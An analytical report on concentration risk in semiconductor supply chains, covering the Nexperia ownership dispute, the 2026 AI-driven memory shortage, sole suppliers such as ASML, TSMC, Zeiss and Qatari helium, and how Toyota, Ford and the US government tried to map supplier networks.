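In April 2021 Ashwani Gupta, then Nissan's chief operating officer, told Bloomberg Businessweek that carmakers had not managed their tier 3 and 4 suppliers rigorously and that "Nissan has learned from this". In autumn 2025 Nissan cut output at two factories because it could not get enough cheap chips from Nexperia.

Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. It makes diodes, transistors and other simple components, many of which cost a few cents. The company has chip factories in Germany and England but assembles many of its products in China, according to Everstream's *Risk Round-Up* (2025). About 70 percent of its shipments came from one assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, according to the head of its Chinese business, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Chips made in Europe for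 European carmakers could therefore depend on a factory in southern China.

The United States had put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials had also warned the Dutch government to expect further steps unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.

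On 30 September the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the government had not used since 1952. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government attributes the decision to the improper transfer of assets, money and technology to a foreign entity by Nexperia's chief executive. It says the order was meant to keep the company's products available to Europe in an emergency and let normal production continue. The government doesn't cite American pressure as a reason, but the timing suggests it played a part.

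Some of Nexperia's board members separately went to the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee. Press reports often describe the court's measures and the minister's order as one seizure, but the difference became important later.

On 4 October China blocked exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Later that month the Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so each half of the company was withholding what the other needed. Honda halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, and also slowed production in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz said they were concerned about their supplies.

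Honda's stoppage came 24 days after the export block, which suggests its supply chain held less than four weeks' stock of at least one of these chips. After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas had recommended holding 3.5 to 4.5 months' stock. Carmakers may have paid less attention to Nexperia's parts because they were simple and other companies made equivalents.

Replacing them was harder than it looked. In Evertiq's *Electronic components market* (2026), Jacek Małecki, who runs a Polish component supplier, describes a part that had cost about 15 cents. One replacement would take 45 weeks to arrive, while another was available immediately for $2.80. Buying 100,000 of the faster option would cost an extra $265,000. A carmaker facing a stopped line could easily pay that, but many makers of cheaper devices could not. The buyer also had to test the new part. The European carmakers' association said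 that qualifying alternative suppliers for specific components could take months, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Strains Capacity for Some Automotive Chips, Executives Warn* (2026).

China eased the block in early November, after a trade deal with the United States. On 19 November the Dutch minister called China's measures to restore the chip supply a show of goodwill and suspended his order in response. The court's measures stayed in force, so the title of Jacobs's article, which says the government handed Nexperia back to its Chinese owner, is misleading. Supply did not return to normal, and Honda paused plants in Japan and China around the New Year.

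The two halves of Nexperia have since grown further apart. Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* reports Chinese complaints about a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and an internal goal of moving 90 percent of production sourcing out of China by mid-2026. The Chinese side began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and has resumed work at Dongguan. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation, citing valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026). Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* adds that, in the court's view, the split had severely disrupted production and put customer deliveries at risk.

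In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, its Chinese unit and Zhang for damages it estimates at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber allowed its appointed officials to look for outside investors and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the business. Wingtech said the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

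Nexperia has removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts because it no longer controls them, and it reported $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025. Its revenue fell by only about 1 percent, to $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). That annual figure includes only three months of the dispute, so it is a poor measure of how many deliveries customers missed. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. If both Nexperia and the Chinese units survive, buyers may end up with two sources of similar chips, but they may have to qualify new production lines first.

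### The squeeze of 2026

In 2026 makers of cars and electronics ran short of chips again, this time without a wave of cancellations. AI data centres were taking a growing share of memory chips. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that data centres will consume about 70 percent of memory output in 2026. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and cars. They have shifted production towards a faster type for AI processors. A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to open.

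The prices of some memory chips rose tenfold in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Buyers used to rely on informal long-term deals, but suppliers and customers now want binding contracts of up to five years, with 25 to 30 percent paid in advance. W5 Technologies, an Arizona maker of defence communications equipment, had ordered servers months ahead, but the supplier diverted them to what it called a "more important order". An American developer of driver-assistance systems paid up to 40 times its budgeted price for one component and could not pass the cost on to carmakers. The chief executive of Karma, a small Californian carmaker, flew to South Korea four times in six months and found it very hard to get a memory supplier to commit to a price and a delivery date.

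In June, nine American trade groups, including one for carmakers, asked the US government for help with the memory-chip shortage. They warned that its effects could "deteriorate rapidly" (Insurance Journal, *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices*, 2026). Cars with many digital features are among the products hardest hit, especially in China (Huang, *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed*, 2026).

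The evidence that AI has also reduced the supply of the simpler chips used in cars is weaker. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the company's supply was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity to other products. He also blamed years of underinvestment in older processes. But Nexperia had lost control of the plant that once handled most of its shipments, which must explain part of its shortage. The head of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics described similar bottlenecks at chipmaking and packaging firms, though the company did not attribute the shortage of car chips to AI in its October results.

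InsideEVs' *The AI Boom Is Creating A New Supply Chain Headache For Automakers* reports that the German parts maker Aumovio expects its chip costs to "explode" in 2027 and blames data centres. A supplier about to negotiate prices with carmakers has a motive to say this, but independent accounts describe the same mechanism. S&P Global (2025) had already found that data-centre customers were getting priority over carmakers. Małecki says AI accounts for about 0.2 percent of the types of component on the market but almost half the value of chip sales. AI buyers can reserve capacity for years and help finance new factories, which leaves chipmakers less capacity for other customers. Up to late 2026 the main effects on the car industry were higher costs and uncertain deliveries, with no stoppages on the scale of 2021.

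### What a map would have shown

A supply-network map drawn in 2019 would have shown that competing parts makers and chip companies relied on the same few foundries, above all TSMC. It could also have identified AKM's plant and Naka as hard to replace. In the summer of 2020, at least one foundry was advising its direct customers to order more. Carmakers were three tiers away, but one with this map would have known whom to ask.

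The shortage began when firms changed how much they ordered, while most of the links between them stayed the same. A map of who supplies whom would not have shown that car sales were about to recover or that people at home would buy so many gadgets. The foundries' order books and spare capacity would have been the best warning, but these maps usually leave them out. The US government had to ask chip firms for such figures in a 2021 survey.

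Even a carmaker with a good map of its supply chain and a good forecast could not have increased the supply of chips in 2020. The foundries were full, so an earlier order would have taken capacity from another buyer. An early order still helped the carmaker that placed it. Toyota, which tracked its lower tiers and held up to four months' stock of some chips, came through early 2021 better than most rivals. To reduce the overall shortage, someone would have had to order new mature-chip plants years before the pandemic.

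In Nexperia's case, a map would have revealed most of the danger by showing how many chips passed through Dongguan and, if it recorded ownership, that the company's parent was on an American blacklist. Nobody could have known when China would block exports, but buyers could still have decided that a few weeks' stock of a 15-cent part was too little. For the memory squeeze, a map would have added almost nothing, because buyers already knew the three main makers. They needed a forecast of data-centre spending, made around 2024 and convincing enough for them to sign multi-year contracts.

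## Are lithography machines and advanced chip foundries hidden hubs?

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The foundry TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, including those that AI developers rely on. Customers could not replace either company for years. Both companies are famous, but their suppliers are much less well known.

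### How ASML came to be alone

A lithography machine projects light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and shrinks the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, gives the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ covers other improvements to the optics and the process. Engineers struggle to get k₁ much below 0.3. At that value, the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, reach about 12 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33, and ASML's newest model reaches about 7 at an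 aperture of 0.55. A chipmaker without EUV can print fine patterns using several DUV exposures, but each one adds cost, time and chances for error.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by turning about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into glowing plasma.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than 30 years to develop. Japanese researchers printed the first patterns with EUV light in the mid-1980s, and American national laboratories then took up the research. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a consortium to fund the laboratories' work. ASML gained access to the results, but the American government excluded Nikon, then a leading maker of lithography machines. Nikon and Canon later ended their own EUV programmes. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML €1.38 billion for research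 and bought about 23 percent of its shares. ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2018.

The customers had helped to create their own sole source because even one development programme was hard to afford. A newcomer would now face a company that spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. ASML has rivals only in older technology. Nikon and Canon still sell DUV machines, which print most layers even in advanced chips.

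### How TSMC pulled ahead

TSMC began in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips. It made only chips that other companies designed, so customers could share their designs without helping a competitor. Orders from many customers, especially Apple after 2014, paid for new plants and gave its engineers more wafers to learn from.

Each generation of chips needed more expensive factories, and rivals dropped out. GlobalFoundries and UMC both stopped pursuing the most advanced processes in 2018. Intel, which mainly made its own designs, fell years behind schedule. That left TSMC and Samsung as the only foundries offering these processes for several years.

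TSMC had 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent, the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4, UMC 3.9 and GlobalFoundries 3.2. The Herfindahl index for these shares is about 0.53, equivalent to a market with 1.9 suppliers of equal size. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 73 percent in the first quarter, up from 69 percent at the end of 2024. IDC (2026) expects 44 percent for the year, under a wider definition that also counts companies making their own chips.

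These are shares of revenue from all kinds of chips. They overstate TSMC's share of wafers, since advanced wafers cost far more than mature ones, and understate its share of the most advanced chips. A 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019. That figure is still widely cited but predates the newest plants in the United States.

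### Famous without a disaster

ASML and TSMC show that critical suppliers can be visible before they fail. ASML's customers knew they depended on it in 2012, when they paid to develop its machines. The Dutch government has refused to license EUV exports to China since 2019, and research firms publish TSMC's market share every quarter. An EUV machine costs around €200 million, so nobody overlooks it the way Ford's purchasing group overlooked a cheap sensor. ASML is also a tier 1 supplier that sells directly to chipmakers, so they don't need to map their supply chains to find it.

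Buyers can still overlook their dependence on a famous company. Carmakers had heard of TSMC before 2020, but many had not worked out how many of their microcontrollers it made.

Examples also can't show how many hidden hubs remain, because any hub a report can name has already been found. They can show only whether people noticed a particular hub before or after it failed.

### Inside the machines

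ASML has about 5,100 suppliers and depends completely on a few of them. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is its sole supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and Zeiss's output limits how many machines ASML can build. If Zeiss ended the relationship or stopped production for a long time, ASML writes, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Another German company, Trumpf, is ASML's only source of the powerful lasers that hit the tin droplets.

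There is no public record of either company failing for long enough to stop ASML's deliveries. The closest comparable event was a fire in January 2022 that damaged part of ASML's own factory in Berlin, where it made the clamps that hold wafers inside EUV machines. ASML said within weeks that it expected no significant effect on that year's output.

ASML describes its policy for many parts as "single sourcing, dual competence". This seems to mean that one company supplies the part while another keeps the ability to make it, which resembles Fujimoto's virtual dualization. But ASML admits that a second source is often uneconomic for EUV parts, and there is no evidence that a second company could make Zeiss's mirrors.

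Zeiss is hidden only in the weak sense that most of the buyers who depend on it have never looked it up. Investors can read about it in ASML's annual report, but a phone maker several tiers away has little reason to do so, even though its processors depend on Zeiss's mirrors.

### Photoresists and packages

Chipmakers coat each wafer with photoresist, the light-sensitive layer that records the pattern. Industry estimates usually put Japanese companies' share at about 90 percent of the world market, and nearly all of the market for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) photoresist. The main suppliers include JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, so photoresist has no single source overall. But chipmakers tune a process to one company's recipe and must qualify any replacement, so a particular production line may well depend on a single supplier.

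Photoresists made headlines in 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exporting them to South Korea. Earlier that year, TSMC had to scrap a large number of wafers because a batch of photoresist, though delivered on time, was contaminated. TSMC put the loss at about $550 million of revenue for the quarter. A buyer that tracks only missed deliveries would not see this risk.

Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company known for its seasoning, makes the insulating film between the layers of wiring in the small boards that connect a processor to the rest of a computer. It claims to supply nearly 100 percent of the film used in the main personal computers, and industry estimates put its share for high-performance processors above 95 percent. The film drew attention when these boards ran short in 2020–2022. Ajinomoto kept delivering, and supply was limited more by the capacity of the factories that turn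 the film into boards.

Nittobo makes a glass cloth that stiffens the boards and expands very little when hot. It is estimated to have most of the market for the best grade. The company became more widely known in 2025, when demand for AI processors exceeded what its output could support. As in the memory squeeze, the shortage occurred while the dominant plant was running normally.

### Quartz from Spruce Pine

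To make wafers, manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles at more than 1,400°C. Impurities in the crucible would spoil the silicon, so the crucible's inner layer must be extremely pure quartz. Most of this quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Published estimates of the area's share range from about 70 to more than 90 percent, and they are hard to check because the companies there keep their sales secret.

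Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, process the quartz, but splitting orders between them does not protect a buyer against a flood in the valley. Both stopped work on 26 September 2024, when floods from Hurricane Helene cut power, roads and railways. Their plants escaped the worst of the damage, and both had restarted production by about the middle of October. No large chipmaker reported lost output. Stocks of quartz and finished crucibles appear to have covered the interruption.

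Specialists had always known about the town, and the journalist Vince Beiser had given it a chapter in a 2018 book about sand, but news reports presented it as a discovery. The hurricane made many more people aware of it. The quick recovery does not prove that the supply is secure, because a storm that wrecked the processing plants could have stopped it for much longer.

### Helium from Qatar

The loss of Qatar's helium has lasted much longer. Gas companies extract helium as a by-product of natural gas. Chip plants use it to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals. In 2025 Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres, or one-third, and the United States produced 81 million, according to Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS).

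Qatar produces its helium at one industrial complex, Ras Laffan, and normally ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. War with Iran closed the strait, and production at Ras Laffan stopped on 2 March 2026 after Iranian strikes. South Korea had bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which include helium, rose from 46 percent to nearly 88 percent in four years, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

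The danger of a helium supply disruption was already known. The USGS put helium on its list of critical minerals in 2018, then later removed it because domestic supply seemed secure. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* quotes a 2023 warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association that a disruption would probably cause "shocks to the global semiconductor manufacturing industry". The same article calls Ras Laffan one of only two plants in the world that can make helium for chips. This appears to conflict with Goodin, who counts nine plants in the United States alone that make or purify helium to at least 99.997 percent, although some chipmaking steps may need a purer grade.

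Other governments then made the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April (La Nación, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*), and China imposed a temporary ban on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). Spot prices have tripled since the war began, and American exports have risen by 70 percent (CBS News, *Helium is way more important than you might think*). The United States exported 38 million cubic metres in 2025, so a 70 percent increase sustained for a year would add about 27 million, or 42 percent of what Qatar used to produce. Part of the increase comes from underground stores, which will not last indefinitely.

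Even so, chip production did not stop. The ten largest foundries earned record revenue in the second quarter of 2026, just after the loss of Ras Laffan, and TSMC shipped more wafers than in the first quarter. In November a chemist told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. She works at a university, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the foundries' results. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

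Chipmakers probably managed because they can outbid other users. A chip plant can pay three times the old price for helium because the gas is a tiny part of its costs. In the United States, about 17 percent of helium is used for lifting, such as in balloons, the same share as for chips, optical fibre and controlled atmospheres combined. Switching to other gases would help much less. Goodin says rare gases can replace helium where a process needs only an inert atmosphere, but the world produces less than half a percent as much neon as helium.

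By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Wang (2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*) warns that the switch creates a new dependence. CBS News cites Wyoming officials as saying that most American helium comes from a single facility in their state. Marketplace puts the whole state's share of world supply at 20 percent, which would be a little under half of American output, so "most" may be an exaggeration, though the share is still large for one plant.

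Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ widely. The consultant Phil Kornbluth told Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that it would probably end at once if the Strait of Hormuz opened, while Qatar has said that Ras Laffan needs at least three years to return to full operation. Both can be right, because the strikes damaged two of the 14 units that liquefy natural gas there, about 17 percent of capacity, and the other 12 could return within weeks of safe passage, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* (2026). By early November, gas loadings had recovered to about half of their pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). Helium should follow roughly the same path because it comes from the same gas, but gas loadings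 are only an indirect sign of helium supply.

### What could replace each hub

How soon the loss of a hub affects buyers depends on whether they use up what it supplies. Chip plants consume helium and photoresist every day. They buy lithography machines once and keep them, and ASML says about 95 percent of the machines it has sold in 30 years are still in use. If ASML closed, existing plants would keep making chips until they ran short of spare parts and technical support, but new plants would have no machines to install. If TSMC closed, its customers would run out of processors within months.

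The times in this table are rough judgments from the cases above and from how long chipmakers usually need for qualification.

| Supply | Most likely replacement | Time to replace most of it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | A new maker | A decade or more |
| Zeiss optics, Trumpf lasers | A new maker, with their engineers' help | Many years |
| TSMC's advanced chips | Samsung or Intel, after redesign | Several years |
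| Insulating film, glass cloth | Smaller rivals | One to several years |
| Photoresist | Another Japanese company | Months to two years |
| Spruce Pine quartz | Other deposits, synthetic quartz | Months to several years |
| Helium from Qatar | Other producers, at a higher price | Weeks to months for chipmakers |

TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had devices made with their 2-nanometre processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. However, process names are marketing labels, and being first does not mean being able to produce in volume. Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung is still working on its yield, the proportion of chips that are usable. Samsung's market share fell in the second quarter, while TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines were fully booked. A customer that wanted to switch foundries would also have to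 redesign its chip, because each foundry has its own design rules.

TSMC's new plants outside Taiwan reduce the risk that an earthquake or blockade there would stop all its production, but they do not reduce dependence on TSMC itself. The company has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024 and plans more advanced lines there. It also runs a plant for older processes in Japan and is building one in Germany. However, it keeps most of its research and its newest processes in Taiwan. Samsung's plant in Texas and Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with government backing that aims for mass production in 2027, would add factories under other owners.

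China has the strongest motive to find substitutes because it cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC has instead used repeated DUV exposures to make chips of roughly the 7-nanometre class, which were found in a Huawei phone in 2023. This method requires more steps and probably produces more faulty chips. In April 2025 China's natural resources ministry also announced deposits of high-purity quartz in Henan and Xinjiang, though finding a deposit is much easier than refining the quartz to the purity needed for crucibles.

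Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One of the main obstacles was the precision optics, which ASML gets from Zeiss.

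## How much of their supply networks can companies and governments map?

In early 2012, a year after the Tohoku earthquake, Toyota had mapped the supply chains of only about half of its 500 or more direct suppliers in Japan. The other half had refused to tell it everything about their suppliers and locations, for competitive reasons. Few companies were in a better position to ask, since Toyota was one of the world's largest buyers of car parts and had just lost months of output.

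### Toyota's first map

SCDigest's *Toyota Taking Massive Effort to Reduce Its Supply Chain Risk in Japan* (2012) reports what Shinichi Sasaki, Toyota's executive vice president for purchasing, told Reuters. Toyota had mapped half of its supply chain and found about 1,500 production sites. Sasaki estimated that about 300 of these were "at-risk" and were the sole sources of almost 1,000 parts. He said Toyota's belief that it had a "total grip" on its supply chain had "proved to be an illusion".

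Published counts of Toyota's direct suppliers in Japan differ. Fujimoto gives about 400. Just Auto, citing an interview Sasaki gave to the Nikkei newspaper, gives some 200 "primary suppliers" whom Toyota had asked for details at the end of 2011. The 200 may be the suppliers that answered, since that is roughly half of 400 or 500. The database could estimate the effect of losing a factory only if a supplier had disclosed that factory, so Matsuo's statement that by the summer of 2011 it could do this for any factory in Japan looks too generous.

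A company that knows half of its suppliers' sources can see much less than half of the dependence those suppliers share. Suppose one plant supplies three of Toyota's direct suppliers, and each has an even chance of disclosing its sources. Toyota would see all three links only one time in eight. Half the time it would see one link or none, so it could not tell that any of its suppliers share the plant.

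Toyota asked suppliers that would not disclose their supply chains for a commitment instead. According to Sasaki, they agreed to make changes that would let them resume production within two weeks of a disaster. Toyota could not easily check this commitment without the information they were withholding. Sasaki had already told Reuters in 2011, as Just Auto reported, that Toyota would ask suppliers of single-site parts to hold perhaps a few months' stock or make their plants safe against any earthquake or tsunami. Toyota also planned to use common designs for about half of its 4,000 to 5,000 components within four years, so that each part would sell in large enough numbers to justify a second factory.

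### RESCUE

The map grew into a database called RESCUE, short for Reinforce Supply Chain Under Emergency. In 2015 Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Tracking 13,000 Suppliers in Japan* cited a Nikkei report that the system covered 13,000 suppliers and about 30,000 factories, reached as far as the tenth tier, and tracked 4,000 "essential" components. Fujimoto gives the same totals but says that the 4,000 items are nearly all of Toyota's parts. His description is probably more accurate, because 4,000 is the lower end of the range Toyota gave for its number of components in 2012.

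*Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains*, Science & Technology Office Tokyo's copy of a 2019 newspaper article, gives a much larger number, 400,000 "parts suppliers" on the system. These are almost certainly items, not companies. Resilinc, which sells supply-chain software, quotes a journalist who describes a database of some 400,000 items reaching ten layers down. That would be about 100 entries for each of the 4,000 components. For a headlamp, RESCUE lists the maker of the lens, the company that treats its surface, and the suppliers of the resin, paint and additives, with the locations of their plants.

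Toyota's direct suppliers collect most of this information. For each item, they record every company further down the chain and the name and address of the production site, a Toyota spokesperson told Williams in *A stronger supply chain since Fukushima*. About 97 percent of the 13,000 suppliers have no contract with Toyota and no duty to share information with it. They cooperate partly because Toyota has promised to use the database only to prepare for and respond to disasters, and never in price negotiations. Fujimoto says many of them had not known that their products ended up in Toyota's cars. He thinks learning this made them more committed, since they could now expect Toyota's help after a disaster, though this effect was not measured.

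Supply chain databases need updating because suppliers change their sources without telling the firms above them. Suppose that a hypothetical 5 percent of the links in a database become wrong each year and nobody corrects them. After three years, 86 percent of the links are still right, but all four links in a chain from Toyota to a tier 4 plant are still right in only 54 percent of cases. The map therefore becomes outdated fastest in the lower tiers, where hidden hubs are. Toyota does update its database, which an outside company maintains.

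Sasaki said in 2012 that Toyota would make efforts similar to RESCUE in the United States and Europe, but Fujimoto's account, first published in 2018, describes a database that still covered mostly the domestic supply chain.

### Half a day instead of weeks

Toyota used the system after an earthquake off Niigata, on Japan's north-west coast, on 18 June 2019. The Japan Times reported that the company took half a day to confirm that its parts supply had suffered no damage, compared with three weeks to identify the damage in 2011. Toyota puts the 2011 search at about two weeks, and Barrett (2021), in *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down*, also compares two weeks with 12 hours.

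The 2019 search was easier than the one in 2011. The 2019 earthquake was far smaller, and Toyota only had to establish that nothing was wrong, while in 2011 it had to trace hundreds of missing parts through damaged towns with poor communications. The half-day figure therefore shows how fast Toyota can rule out a problem. An earthquake near Fukushima in February 2021 was a better test because it did affect some suppliers. Toyota searched the database by address for suppliers in the area and checked them one by one, starting where the shaking had been strongest. It told Williams that the impact was much smaller than in 2011, which is unsurprising after a weaker earthquake, and that not all suppliers had been fully ready.

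A search by address can find suppliers hit by an earthquake or flood. When the Kinu River overflowed in September 2015, a Toyota manager showed Fujimoto a live map on his phone of some 30,000 sites, none of them flooded. Nissan and Mazda have built similar systems. Nissan's identifies the suppliers in a stricken area, the parts they make and the car models that need those parts. It would not have warned of a dispute over ownership and exports like Nexperia's.

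Only Toyota can use RESCUE, so a small supplier may have to give the same details to several carmakers in different formats. In March 2021 BMW, Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz, the software company SAP and other firms founded Catena-X, which aims to give its members a common supplier database for Europe's car industry. A shared system could reveal that competing carmakers depend on the same plant. It also makes the secrecy problem harder, because a supplier must worry about all its customers and its competitors seeing its data. Barrett says the project has not resolved questions of data ownership and privacy.

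### Ford's ranking of supplier sites

Ford had about 1,400 direct suppliers with 4,400 sites, and hundreds of thousands of suppliers below them. Its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of the direct suppliers' sites alone would take two or three years and be out of date when finished. In the study introduced earlier, Simchi-Levi and colleagues therefore reversed the usual order by first calculating what losing each site would cost Ford, whatever the cause. They left the probabilities of disruption and the detailed questions about lower tiers for the sites whose loss would be costly.

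The ranking took four steps:

1. Ford's purchasing, production-planning and sales systems supplied the links between parts, sites and car models, along with the stocks of each part.
2. The model removed one site and calculated Ford's time to survive without it.
3. It then removed the site for its whole time to recover and recorded the lost cars or profit.
4. After repeating this for every site, it divided each loss by the largest one, which gave every site a score between 0 and 1.

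The analysis covered 4,534 sites. Losing any one of 2,773 of them (61 percent) would not have reduced Ford's car production. Another 408 sites (9 percent) were in the very high impact group. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. A two-week stoppage at one of the sites Ford newly classed as high-impact would have cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue.

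The ranking led Ford to give about 1,500 sites a larger share of its risk-management resources, and Ford found that more than 400 sites in its monitoring programme posed no significant risk. The study reports that 2,600 sites had some effect on output, whereas the count above implies 1,761. The two figures may come from different runs of the model, since the results change with the level of stocks.

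Because Ford's spending on a supplier did not predict its loss from a disruption there, Simchi-Levi and colleagues recommended treating cheap and expensive parts differently. Ford can press a major supplier to run plants in two regions. It has little influence over a supplier that sells it a few cheap parts, so it must hold stock, find a second source or redesign the part. A redesign can let several products share a part, which increases Ford's orders and therefore its bargaining power.

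The study has a serious gap when it comes to hidden hubs, because almost all the sites in its ranking were in tier 1 or belonged to Ford. Yet one reason for the project was the failure of a tier 2 supplier in the 2011 Thai floods, which stopped one of Ford's most profitable product lines worldwide. Removing sites one at a time also misses shared plants. In the earlier example of a carmaker with three makers of control units, the smallest maker might score low because the other two could cover for it, but losing their shared microcontroller plant would stop all three. The model can remove several sites at once, but its users need a map of the lower tiers to know which sites to remove together.

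### What chipmakers would not tell Washington

Governments can ask every firm in an industry at once, which no carmaker can do. The US Commerce Department tried this during the chip shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), published on 24 September, gave companies until 8 November to answer.

The bureau, part of the department, asked chip firms to list the products with the largest order backlogs, where they made and packaged each one, and each product's top three customers with their shares of sales. It also asked about stocks, delivery times in 2019 and 2021, and how firms divided up scarce chips. Buyers had to say which chips were hardest to get, how many they expected to receive in the next six months, how much production they had delayed and how much they bought through distributors. The bureau asked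 buyers who supplied them only in a question about broken delivery promises, so the links between factories and users had to come from the chip firms' customer lists.

Most chip firms did not name their customers. Bloomberg reported that TSMC gave no customer-specific information. Samsung said its contracts prevented it from naming customers. ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* reported that 67 companies had answered by 9 November and about 40 had made their answers public, most without customer information. The Commerce Department then accepted figures by industry instead of customer names. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can force companies to answer, but said on the day of the deadline that she hoped not to need it.

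The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses to its request for information on the semiconductor supply chain, including some from nearly every major chipmaker. Its report, *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, identifies a lack of factory capacity as the main bottleneck and lists the types of chip in shortest supply, including microcontrollers made with older processes. Its best-known finding is that chip buyers' median inventory fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' supply in 2021.

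That median comes from only 25 users of chips, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. It also covers only the chips that these firms had named as hardest to get, and a firm is likely to name the chips it has nearly run out of. The median is good evidence that some factories could not have kept running through a stoppage of a few weeks at a chip plant, but weak evidence of chip stocks in general. The survey measured the shortage fairly well but revealed almost nothing about who depended on whom.

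### Mapping one part at a time

A small supply chain is much easier to trace. Most US Navy surface ships, and many of its submarines, purify their drinking water with bromine. RAND's *Supply Chain Uncertainty and Responses* (2025) found that one company makes the cartridges for these systems and buys all its resin from one supplier. Both firms are small and sell almost exclusively to the Navy.

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, examined the chain through tabletop exercises, in which people from industry and government work through an imagined disruption. In a second exercise, officials discussed other items that the military needs and few civilians buy. Two firms in a row with no alternative are a clear weakness, but they are not a hidden hub in the sense used here because they have one main buyer. A gap in Navy orders could also bankrupt them, a risk that a chip plant with thousands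 of customers does not face. The case is mainly useful for showing how much effort mapping takes, because examining one product with a two-step chain required a dedicated study.

The Navy is also expanding a trial version of an assessment tool for critical chemicals. According to Navy ManTech's *Defending the Supply Chain* (2025), a manufacturing centre that works on explosives and propellants could not deal with shortages of these chemicals because it lacked a clear view of their supply chains.

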